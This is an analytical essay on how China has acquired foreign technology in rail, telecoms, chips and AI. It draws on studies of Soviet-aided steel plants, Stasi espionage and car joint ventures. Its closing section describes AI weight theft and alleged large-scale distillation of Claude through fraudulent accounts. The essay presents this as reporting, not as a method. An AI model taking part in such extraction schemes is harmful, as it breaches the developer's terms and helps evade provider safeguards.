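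A former US Commerce Department official told Nikkei Asia that the controls had slowed China's advanced chipmaking. People involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters much the same. They have little obvious reason to exaggerate the harm. SMIC's lack of EUV machines is also a plausible reason it has not moved beyond its refined 7 nm processes.

Others argue that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers. Sanne van der Lugt, of the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, told Sterling that the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". SMEE's history supports this. It had state backing for two decades but sold few advanced machines while chipmakers could choose ASML's. Now SMIC and CXMT accept lower yields to try domestic equipment, and give its makers data that only a working factory can produce.

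Both arguments can be right, because they concern different companies. The controls have held back Chinese chipmakers but also made them better customers for Chinese toolmakers. The net effect depends partly on whether Chinese tools become good enough to replace the ones the controls blocked. Chinese lithography tools are not yet good enough, though the ASML machines China bought before the rules tightened have reduced the immediate damage.

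The export controls explain only part of the rise of Chinese toolmakers. China's government was already funding the toolmakers, and since the end of 2025 it has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. That rule would help Chinese toolmakers even if Washington lifted every restriction.

### Etching and deposition

Chinese companies have done much better in etching and deposition than in lithography. Etching machines remove material from a wafer, often with a plasma of reactive gas, while deposition machines add thin films to it. Domestic suppliers provided over 40 per cent of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025, but only 18 per cent of the lithography equipment, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of the domestic lithography machines were for older chips or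 packaging.

The Beijing company Naura became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2025, ahead of KLA. Its revenue was 27.14 billion yuan in the first nine months of that year, compared with 6.05 billion in all of 2020. The Tom's Hardware article *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* calls the etching, deposition and cleaning tools from Naura, AMEC and ACM Research world-class. YMTC, the flash memory maker, bought roughly half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted its purchases in 2022, and is now moving towards factories equipped mostly with Chinese tools.

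Sales in a protected market do not prove quality. A Chinese equipment executive told Nikkei Asia that most domestic machines still could not match the leading foreign ones. In March 2026 the heads of Naura and YMTC and a co-founder of SMIC called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". Still, Chinese chipmakers use these machines in mass production, a stage no Chinese immersion DUV machine had reached by the autumn of 2026.

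An engineer at Naura said that chipmakers also share the data, formulas and settings from the leading foreign machines with Chinese suppliers, who use them to tune their own machines. A factory can try a Chinese etching machine on one undemanding step and keep foreign machines on the others, so it loses relatively few wafers if the trial goes badly. Lithography machines can start on undemanding layers too, but each costs far more and cannot print anything without precision optics that China cannot yet produce.

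## What studies of licensed and stolen technology have measured

To measure what acquired know-how achieved, economists have to compare the firms or industries that received it with similar ones that received less. The rail patent study used cities without train factories as its comparison group, but the factories that got licences also got huge orders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the licences. A better comparison would use firms that received or missed out on know-how by accident, for reasons unrelated to how good they were, as happened when the Sino-Soviet alliance of the 1950s ended.

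### Machines with and without training

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build huge industrial works known as the 156 Projects, though the final number was 139. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed the 304 steel plants among them, using internal annual reports from 1949 to 2000. Each plant was a copy of a Soviet one and was due to receive modern Soviet machines and, for about three years, Soviet experts to train its engineers, supervisors and technicians. In the meantime, all the plants ran on old Chinese equipment.

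Deliveries ran late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed machines meant for China, and experts had to wait for translators who were still learning Chinese. Then the two governments fell out, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. By that time 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

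Plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were meant to copy the same works in Volgograd. A fire destroyed Taiyuan's blast furnace before it left the Soviet Union. Soviet experts reached Baotou in 1958 but had to go home before they could visit Tangshan. Gardner Clark, an American specialist who toured the plants in the early 1960s, found systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same kind of furnace, workers were copying Soviet designs without thinking and scrapping an enormous amount of steel.

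Two subtractions separate know-how from equipment:

Effect of machines = (machines only) − (neither)

Added effect of training = (machines and training) − (machines only)

Each term is the change in a group's output since before the transfers. Machines alone raised output by 12 per cent after seven years, but the advantage then shrank and was statistically indistinguishable from zero after 20 years. Training added 7.9 per cent within two years, 19.1 per cent within 20 and 48.7 per cent after 40.

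Some of the training helped immediately. A Soviet sampling method cut the time to analyse molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so staff could check quality during production instead of at the end. The long-term gain seems to have come from later technology. By the late 1960s the Soviet machines were obsolete and China could import very little, but plants whose engineers had been trained had gained absorptive capacity. They were more likely to develop the newer oxygen steelmaking process themselves and to replace their Soviet equipment with continuous casting. They also opened their own technical schools, which spread the skills beyond the people the Soviet experts had taught.

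The method works only if the delays had nothing to do with a plant's prospects. Giorcelli and Li checked this by comparing the three groups before the transfers, and found that they had similar output, productivity and staff, and were improving at similar rates. But no plant received training without machines, so the results cannot show what training would have done alone. The plants with untrained staff also could not get training elsewhere, because a Western embargo lasted until at least 1978. A company that buys a machine today can usually pay somebody else to teach its staff, so missing the supplier's training may matter less.

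Plants could also succeed without bringing lasting prosperity to their regions. Giorcelli and Li cite research by Stephan Heblich and colleagues, who found that counties with these projects were well ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost the advantage by 2010, because they had overspecialised and innovated less.

### Stolen information and the productivity gap

East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, kept a database of the technical information its informants in the West sent back. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate what the theft was worth.

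The database lists 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff labelled each with keywords, such as "microcomputer", "metallurgy" or "IBM". In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries. They counted an item towards an industry if at least one of its keywords matched that industry. They could place 151,627 items this way, and 100,279 of those concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

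They then compared the stolen information each industry received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Industries that received more stolen information closed more of the gap, or fell behind more slowly.

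They estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper puts average West German productivity in 1989 at 2.89 times East Germany's, so the East was at about 35 per cent of the Western level and would have been at about 30 per cent without espionage. Two decades of spying therefore gained East Germany roughly five percentage points. In electronics, according to the working paper, the East was at about 19 per cent of the Western level and would otherwise have been at 15.

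The size of the average effect is uncertain, since the 2017 version gave a smaller one, but its direction is more certain. Planners may have spied hardest for industries they were already favouring in other ways, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who were in place at the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of informants. Both analyses gave slightly larger effects. The stolen information also had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other rich countries, as one would expect if it helped only East Germany.

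Theft seems to have displaced domestic research, because East German patent applications fell when espionage increased. The main estimates hold patenting constant, so they leave out any growth that East Germany lost by doing less research. In remarks reprinted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader." The historian Kristie Macrakis said in the same article that East German espionage reached its limits in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country turned to advanced computing and memory chips. A lack of material was not the cause. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip in 1986, and informants had delivered chips and manufacturing information by 1988.

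In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin doubts that the Stasi's technical espionage was worth much. He follows one of its most capable agents, Gerhardt Ronneberger, and argues that the agency was better at observing than at understanding what it saw. One agent's career is too little evidence to judge 16 industries, but Zatlin's account is compatible with Glitz and Meyersson's statistics. They found that the gains came mainly from a few high-quality items, so most of the spying could have been useless. The gains were also larger in industries already closer to the West German level, which again suggests that recipients needed to know a good deal beforehand.

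### How quality spread through car joint ventures

For many years, foreign carmakers had to form joint ventures to build and sell cars in China, and they could own at most half of each venture. In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2024) asked whether this requirement improved the cars that the Chinese partners sold under their own brands. They used surveys of new owners by the market researcher J.D. Power, which cover faults and performance in 19 categories, including engines and interiors.

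| Defects per 100 cars | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese makers with a joint venture | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese makers without one | 348 | 133 |

The carmakers with a foreign partner eliminated 362 defects per 100 cars, and those without one eliminated 215. The difference of 147 is not a reliable measure of a partner's effect, because the carmakers with partners were all state-owned and started with much worse cars, so they had more easy faults to fix.

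Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each model's strengths relative to its own overall quality. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance built cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW built fuel-efficient ones. If knowledge passed through the ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have had relatively good engines and FAW's relatively good fuel economy. This pattern appeared across the industry, but it was weak. About 9.8 per cent of a joint-venture model's advantage in a category carried over to its Chinese partner's cars of the same class.

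To turn this into a share of the total improvement, they assumed that overall quality spread at the same rate as these particular strengths. The partners' own cars had 498 defects per 100 in 2001, while joint-venture cars averaged 179 over the whole period:

(498 − 179) × 0.098 ≈ 31

The ownership link accounts for about 8.3 per cent of the total fall of 375 defects in the partners' cars. Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) kept this figure in the published article.

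The 8.3 per cent measures what a Chinese maker gained from having a foreign partner of its own, when foreign companies were already in the country. It leaves out any knowledge that spread equally to all Chinese makers, for example when a parts supplier learned to meet Volkswagen's standards and then sold to everyone. The other 92 per cent came partly from knowledge like this and partly from the Chinese makers' own efforts. Nobody has separated the two, so the share that would have happened without foreign companies is unknown.

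Know-how seems to have spread mainly through employees who changed jobs. Using LinkedIn profiles and a database of parts suppliers, Bai and colleagues attribute 34 per cent of the extra spread between partners to the movement of workers and 14 per cent to shared suppliers. About half remains unexplained. These shares are rough, because workers may have moved between companies that were already alike. Formal technology sales hardly mattered, since joint ventures were the source of only 27 of the industry's 10,626 patent transfers and licences.

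The spread was also slow. It appeared only for ventures formed before 2000 and was clearest in partnerships that had lasted more than ten years.

A simulation of the whole Chinese economy produced a much larger estimate of foreign companies' contribution. ITIF (2024) reports that, in this simulation, China's stock of technological know-how would be about 21 per cent smaller if none had spread from companies with foreign investors. This figure includes knowledge that reached firms with no foreign partner, so both it and the 8.3 per cent could well be correct. But the 21 per cent depends heavily on what the economists assumed about how knowledge spreads.

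### Lasting gains and remaining gaps

In the steel results, whether the gain lasted depended on whether training came with the machines. In the East German and car results, the gap narrowed but did not close. Chinese-brand cars had 65 per cent more defects than joint-venture cars in 2001 and still had about a third more in 2014. East Germany's informants sent more information in 1988 than in any other full year on record, but its industry was still far behind.

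These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Giorcelli and Li compared Chinese plants with one another, and a plant can outperform the others for 40 years while still trailing the best in Japan. The East German and car studies measured the gap with a foreign competitor, so only they could have detected parity, and neither found that acquired know-how had produced it by itself.

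Theft could also narrow a gap by weakening the leader. Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from American companies, 129 of them attributed to China. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40 per cent lower than expected from other firms in its industry. Failed attempts had no such effect. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60 per cent over a decade, but Chinese exports in those sectors did not rise on net.

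The true losses are probably smaller than these estimates. The data include only detected thefts, and companies that stop a theft may be better run than those that don't, which would make the failed attempts a poor comparison. The finding about China is even weaker, because Chinese exports rose in sectors where the theft had failed.

### From steel and cars to faster industries

The same gain buys less time in an industry that moves quickly. If acquired know-how makes a firm better by a fixed percentage, and the frontier improves at a steady rate, then:

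Years gained = log(1 + gain) ÷ log(1 + yearly improvement at the frontier)

A 20 per cent gain equals about nine years of progress if the frontier improves by 2 per cent a year, but only about six months if it improves by 40 per cent. An acquisition in a fast-moving field may well bring a gain of more than 20 per cent, but it will also go out of date sooner.

The evidence mostly fits the idea that stolen technology helps less in industries where technology changes faster. Kao and Tadepalli found the heaviest revenue losses in industries that spent relatively little on research. They suggest that in faster-changing industries the stolen technology would soon have been obsolete. East Germany took far more information about computers and electronics than about anything else, and was still at a fifth of the Western level.

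The benefit of training probably carries over better than that of machines, because trained engineers could adopt the technology that came next. But the Soviet experts taught mathematics, maintenance and quality control, which stay useful for decades. An engineer who brings the details of one current process may have much less to offer two process generations later. The car results are discouraging for a fast-moving industry if knowledge really takes ten years to pass between partners. A company that hires a whole team at once can presumably learn faster.

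The older results may understate what acquisition can do now, because managers in Mao's China and East Germany worked to output targets and faced little competition. They had less reason to make good use of new knowledge than a Chinese company that could lose its customers.

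## What separates the sectors that caught up from those that did not

Chinese firms obtained foreign know-how in rail, telecoms and semiconductors, including lithography machines, but they caught up only in rail and telecoms. The table compares six conditions that could explain the difference. Its entries are judgments, and an expert in these industries might change several.

| Industry | Result by late 2026 | Willing, competing sellers | Knowledge that can be written down | Capable recipients | Access to complementary inputs | Market accepts inferior early products | Speed of the frontier |
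|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | Caught up | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Slow |
| Telephone switches | Caught up | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fairly fast |
| Mobile networks | Caught up | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | Yes | Fast |
| Processors | Over 6 years behind | For older processes | Partly | Yes, by about 2015 | Mostly, until 2019 | Rarely, until 2020 | Fast |
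| Memory | 3–4 years behind | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Only at a loss | Fast |
| Lithography | About 17 years behind in DUV | No | Little | Partly | No | Only recently | Slow |

Rail is marked "no" for inferior early products because the railways ministry turned away Chinese trains that were not yet reliable and bought licensed ones that worked from the start. The factories had guaranteed orders, but that is a separate advantage. Mobile networks are marked "partly" for sellers because competitors did not sell Huawei their base-station designs, though it could buy patent licences and consultants' advice. The processor gap is longer than CEIAS's estimate of three to five years because it is measured from TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020, which SMIC has still not matched. Lithography counts as slow because ASML still sells improved versions of the immersion machine it introduced in 2004, and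 EUV took more than a decade to reach commercial use.

### Testing the conditions

Competing sellers saved China money on trains, but Huawei and CXMT made substantial progress without them. Willing sellers also did not guarantee that a sector would catch up. Lucent and NEC both supplied Chinese chip projects in the 1990s, and neither project produced a chipmaker near the frontier.

Knowledge that people can write down is easier to transfer, and this probably helped in rail and switches. But companies that never built a good base station had the same access to the public 5G specifications as those that did. In rail and switches, companies could also buy the parts that were hard to make, so it is difficult to tell how much the documents contributed.

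The table omits state funding because all six industries received it, so it cannot explain why their results differ. State funding kept CXMT operating through nearly a decade of losses, but it could not buy the failed start-up Hongxin an experienced workforce, or SMIC an EUV machine once governments had blocked the sale.

All the industries that caught up had firms capable of using the know-how they acquired. Train factories had decades of experience with locomotives, and Huawei had about 10,000 people in research by 2001. But capable engineers are not enough, since the chipmaker SMIC had thousands of them by the late 2010s and still trailed TSMC by four years.

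The clearest difference is whether companies could buy what they could not make. Chinese trains ran for years with foreign brakes and control systems, early Chinese switches used imported chips, and TSMC made Huawei's processors until 2020. The memory maker CXMT could buy lithography machines from ASML, but a Chinese company trying to build those machines needed optics that Zeiss would sell only to ASML. This is probably the main reason China advanced in memory but not in lithography.

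Having TSMC make its chips helps explain why rapid technical change did not stop Huawei from catching up. Chips are the fastest-changing part of a base station, and TSMC kept up with advances in chipmaking, so Huawei could concentrate on radio and software. Each new mobile standard also gave operators a reason to buy new equipment. SMIC, by contrast, had to keep up with advances in chipmaking itself.

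### Do short technology cycles favour latecomers?

The economist Keun Lee, of Seoul National University, argues that a fast frontier can be an advantage. In a 2013 book based on patent data, he finds that successful latecomer economies invested in what he calls short-cycle technologies. Economists usually measure a patent's cycle time by the age of the earlier patents it cites:

Cycle time = average of (year of the patent − year of each patent it cites)

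A patent from 2000 that cites patents from 1998, 1996 and 1991 has a cycle time of five years. In a field with short cycles, the leaders' accumulated knowledge loses value quickly, so a newcomer has less to learn before it can compete.

Three of the six cases fit the theory that latecomers catch up more easily in fast-moving fields. China caught up in switches and mobile networks, which both moved fairly fast, and is far behind in lithography, which moves slowly. The other three do not fit, because China caught up in rail, a slow field, and trails in processors and memory, which are fast ones. That result is no better than chance, although a proper test would measure each field's speed with patent citations instead of rough labels.

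Rho, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, blame frequent innovation combined with highly cumulative technology, in which each advance builds on earlier ones. They add that the market for standard chips is not divided into segments. A later chapter, *Role of Science and Technology Institutions in Limited Catch-up*, explains that latecomers therefore have no low-end niche to enter first. Chinese telephone switch makers had such a niche in the countryside.

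According to the general theory, frequent innovation helps latecomers, yet it hurts them in chips. These claims can both be true if frequent innovation helps only where new knowledge replaces the old. Patent citations may not show this well, because a chipmaking patent may cite only recent work even when the factory using it depends on decades of experience with yield that no patent mentions.

The success of South Korea and Taiwan is also hard to explain by technology alone. Both were behind China in chips in 1965, yet both later reached the frontier of this fast-moving, cumulative industry. Lee (2014), in *Hypothesizing a theory of technological turning points*, himself asks whether cycle time alone can explain so complex a process. Lee, Gao and Li (2017), in *Industrial catch-up in China*, compare four Chinese industries and conclude that the type of technology affects a latecomer's chances,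 but that governments and firms also decide the outcome. This conclusion is sensible, but it makes the theory much harder to refute.

They also argue that firms do not ultimately succeed by following the leaders' path. High-speed rail does not fit that claim well, because Chinese manufacturers spent years following foreign designs for conventional wheels and track and are now preparing to run the world's fastest scheduled trains.

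### Does complexity make imitation harder?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that imitation gets harder as technology grows more complex, because an imitator needs expertise in many more fields before it can use foreign designs, and because more of the original maker's knowledge is tacit and spread across thousands of people. A combat aircraft, for example, had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s.

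Their main evidence is a pair of cases. The first began in 1906, when Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all others obsolete. Germany matched it within three to five years, despite having built warships for little more than a decade. When the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets.

China had more help when it set out to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. China had also examined an F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russia had taught Chinese workers to assemble modern fighters. China's J-20 still took about 20 years to develop and bring into service in 2017, roughly as long as the F-22 had taken. According to the article, the J-20 costs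 $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22, and is the inferior aircraft. China spent about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine meant for the J-20 was still not ready in 2019.

The Gillis also consider what it would cost the United States to reproduce its own F-22, which it stopped making in 2011. A 2017 study for the Air Force found that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what the original aircraft had cost to buy, even though the United States owned every drawing. Some of that money would have gone on tools and suppliers, so the figure does not measure lost knowledge alone.

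Robert Farley, an American scholar of military affairs, objected that China was still ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little in a contest between aircraft and radar, because a couple of loose fasteners can make a fighter detectable. They added that stealth had spread very slowly even though a Soviet physicist published the theory behind it in 1962. That slow spread is weaker evidence of how hard stealth is to copy than it seems, since few countries could afford a stealth fighter or had much use for one.

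Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) replied to the article in the journal that had published it, in *Correspondence*. In Gady (2019), *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Mauro Gilli says the most common objection was that a determined government will find a way. He answered that some production skills take a long time to learn, however much a government wants them.

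The claim that imitation is slow has held up better since 2019 than the claim that China remains far behind. The National Interest's *China Has An F-35 Fighter Problem It Might Never Solve* reports that the intended engine for China's J-20 stealth fighter has entered production. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) says China may have as many as 300 J-20s, though it considers their stealth unproven. A teaching page from the Royal Australian Air Force warns against old assumptions, citing two newer Chinese aircraft programmes, and says China now leads innovation. Outsiders cannot measure how visible these aircraft are to radar, so nobody can settle from public evidence whether China remains far behind.

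Among the six industries, lithography fits the Gillis' theory best. EUV machines are extremely complex, and China has made the least progress there. Trains and mobile networks are also complex, but they can be divided into parts that different companies can supply, often to a published standard. The Gillis note that a fighter's systems, by contrast, are so tightly integrated that engineers can hardly separate them. Complexity seems to be a much bigger obstacle when an imitator has to master the whole system at once.

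### Soviet copies of American chips

The Soviet Union tried for decades to build a chip industry by copying. In the early 1960s the Soviet semiconductor expert Boris Malin came back from a year in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) recounts how Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of microelectronics, put the chip under a microscope and told his engineers to copy it.

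The Soviet Union later acquired Western technology on a large scale. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimates that one Soviet programme obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and about 100,000 documents a year. Military research projects used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents. By the early 1980s the country had also acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. Copying one American memory tester saved Soviet engineers several hundred person-years of work.

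The Soviet lag behind the United States in chips fell from ten years in the mid-1970s to about five, according to a CIA document that describes all Soviet integrated circuits on a single piece of silicon as copies of American designs. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found some original Soviet design work, but Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals. It also predicted that the Soviet Union would fall further behind during the 1980s. Copying a chip cannot start until the original exists, so a country that always takes five years to copy one will stay five years behind.

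Output was a bigger problem than design for the Soviet chip industry. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Soviet factories therefore had far fewer faulty chips to learn from. A Japanese company built a complete memory chip plant in Yerevan and supplied enough documentation to build duplicates. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5 per cent of its capacity, which the CIA blamed on poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese machines.

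This is good evidence that complementary inputs are a condition for catching up. It also suggests that a market willing to accept inferior products helps only if customers can complain. Soviet customers mostly had to take what they got, and the CIA listed poor feedback from users among the reasons for the Soviet lag. The historian Chris Miller adds, in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, that the United States had a huge civilian market and suppliers around the world, while the Soviet Union had neither.

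The Soviet case is less conclusive for two reasons. Freethink reports that the CIA arranged for many of the chips reaching Soviet engineers to be faulty. Western governments also restricted exports to the Soviet Union, so its lag alone is not enough to tell whether copying or the embargo was to blame.

### Could export controls explain the whole gap?

For years, Chinese chipmakers could buy most of the equipment they needed, yet SMIC was already about four years behind TSMC at both 28 nm and 14 nm before export controls tightened. The controls therefore don't explain the whole gap. Rho and colleagues were already explaining China's "limited catch-up" in 2015, and *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry* used the same phrase in 2019.

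Western governments already restricted some chipmaking tools in those years, so those controls may explain part of the four-year lag. But GlobalFoundries, which faced no such limits, stopped trying to make the most advanced chips.

By August 2024, China was about five years behind the leaders in high-volume production of leading-edge chips, according to ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024). That gap was only slightly longer than before the export controls tightened, but it has since grown to more than six years. If SMIC would otherwise have stayed four years behind, the controls have set it back at least two years so far, and the delay grows with every year that it cannot make an equivalent chip. If SMIC would have stopped pursuing leading-edge chips, as GlobalFoundries did, the controls have set it back less.

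Export controls explain even less of China's lag in lithography before 2018, when SMEE's main problems were weak suppliers and customers who preferred ASML. In memory, CXMT bought foreign machines fairly freely until October 2022, but even by 2026 most of its output was several generations old.

Controls therefore seem to account for little of the 2019 chip gap but a growing part of today's. They have also changed one of the conditions in the table. Huawei can no longer buy from TSMC, so it buys from SMIC, which gives China's chipmakers the kind of undemanding customer they previously lacked.

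### What six cases can establish

Catching up seems to require both capable recipients and access to complementary inputs. Rail, switches and mobile networks had both while they were catching up. Processors also had both for several years but remained behind, so the two conditions are not sufficient. Willing sellers, written knowledge and tolerant customers appear to help, but each was in short supply in at least one industry that caught up. A fast-moving technological frontier hinders catch-up most when a company has to keep pace alone.

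Six cases cannot support much more than that. Suppose someone filled in the six columns of conditions by tossing a coin for each yes or no. Any one column would have a 1 in 64 chance of matching the results exactly, and the chance that at least one of the six did so is:

1 − (63/64)⁶ ≈ 0.09

That 9 per cent is too low for a real comparison, because anyone who chooses conditions after seeing the results will tend to pick ones that fit. Processors and memory also both depend on lithography, so the three lagging industries may partly be one failure counted three times. Malerba and Lee (2021), in *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers*, argue that catching up is not deterministic and that nobody can plan it in detail. If they are right, meeting even a correct list of conditions would make catching up more likely but would not guarantee it.

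Evidence that the recipient's capability matters comes from the Soviet-aided steel plants as well as these six industries, and the steel plants came close to a natural experiment on training. No comparable study supports the role of complementary inputs. The closest evidence is the contrast between Jinhua and CXMT, but the two firms differed in know-how as well as access to tools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools.

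## What Chinese AI developers have acquired from American laboratories

Chinese AI developers have learned from American laboratories through papers, hiring and, in at least one proven case, the theft of documents. They have also trained their own models on the answers of an American one, a method with no close equivalent in trains or chips.

### Weights, recipes and distillation

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that turn a user's text into a reply. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes. Anyone who stole them could run and modify the model without the expert team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have obtained the weights of a leading closed American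 model, one whose developer keeps the weights private.

A training recipe is the sequence of steps used to produce a model's weights, including which data to use, in what order and with what settings. It helps a developer build its own models, including later ones. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, points out that a valuable secret of this kind may fit in one sentence. Researchers often carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs.

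Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Google researchers described the best-known version in 2015. Their student learned from the probability the teacher gave every possible answer, which contains more information than the answer alone. If the teacher rates a photograph as 90 per cent likely to be a dog, 9 per cent a wolf and almost certainly not a car, the student also learns that dogs look more like wolves than cars. Customers of a commercial language model usually get only text, so a competitor has to collect questions and answers and use them as training examples. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

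Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, a model that reasons step by step, the Hangzhou developer DeepSeek tested how much distillation could improve a smaller model made by Alibaba. One version of the smaller model learned by trial and error from its own attempts, and solved 47 per cent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest. Another was trained by distillation, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and solved 73 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for R1 itself. Distillation therefore helped this model much more than trial and error did, but models at the frontier are far larger and may gain less from it.

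### Papers, released models and researchers

Much of what Chinese developers needed was free. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, in 2017. Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and DeepSeek's first language model, released later that year, largely followed Llama's design. With released weights, engineers can study, run and retrain a finished model, but they don't get the training data or a record of failed experiments.

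Some Chinese researchers trained in the United States. Yang Zhilin, who founded the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. Lohn (2026) argues in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that American policies that put off foreign researchers also helped China's recruitment drives. But DeepSeek did not depend on people returning from abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

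Public research now also flows both ways. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41 per cent worked in China in 2025 and 34 per cent in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Lohn adds that major American companies use Chinese models, which they can run on their own servers.

### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

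The clearest case of theft concerns hardware. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that made its graphics processors more efficient for AI. Prosecutors said he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents, according to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) reports that the documents covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors and the network cards that connect machines in a data centre.

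While still at Google, Ding founded an AI start-up in China. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026) says he secretly worked for two Chinese companies. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Toner calls him the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

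There is no public evidence that either company built a chip or a supercomputer from the documents. Prosecutors did not need to prove that one had, because the law punishes stealing secrets with intent to benefit a foreign government even if the plan fails. Toner notes that chip designs are of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory, which was also Huawei's problem after TSMC stopped making its processors. The networking documents might have been more useful, because a Chinese company could have applied some of the ideas to chips it could buy. Nobody accused Ding of taking model weights or a training recipe, so his case does not help explain why Chinese models are good.

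American AI companies have also lost secrets to hackers. Toner reports that in 2023 an intruder took details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages. In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. She does not attribute either theft to a Chinese company.

### The distillation accusations

As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to distil its models, according to Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini but did not name a company. Anthropic accused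 DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Anthropic published much larger numbers in September. The totals and periods below are from EconoTimes, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

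| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

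These are Anthropic's own counts, and no court has tested them. Anthropic can see the prompts sent from an account but not how its owner used the answers, and some of the traffic may have come from engineers who only wanted help with their code.

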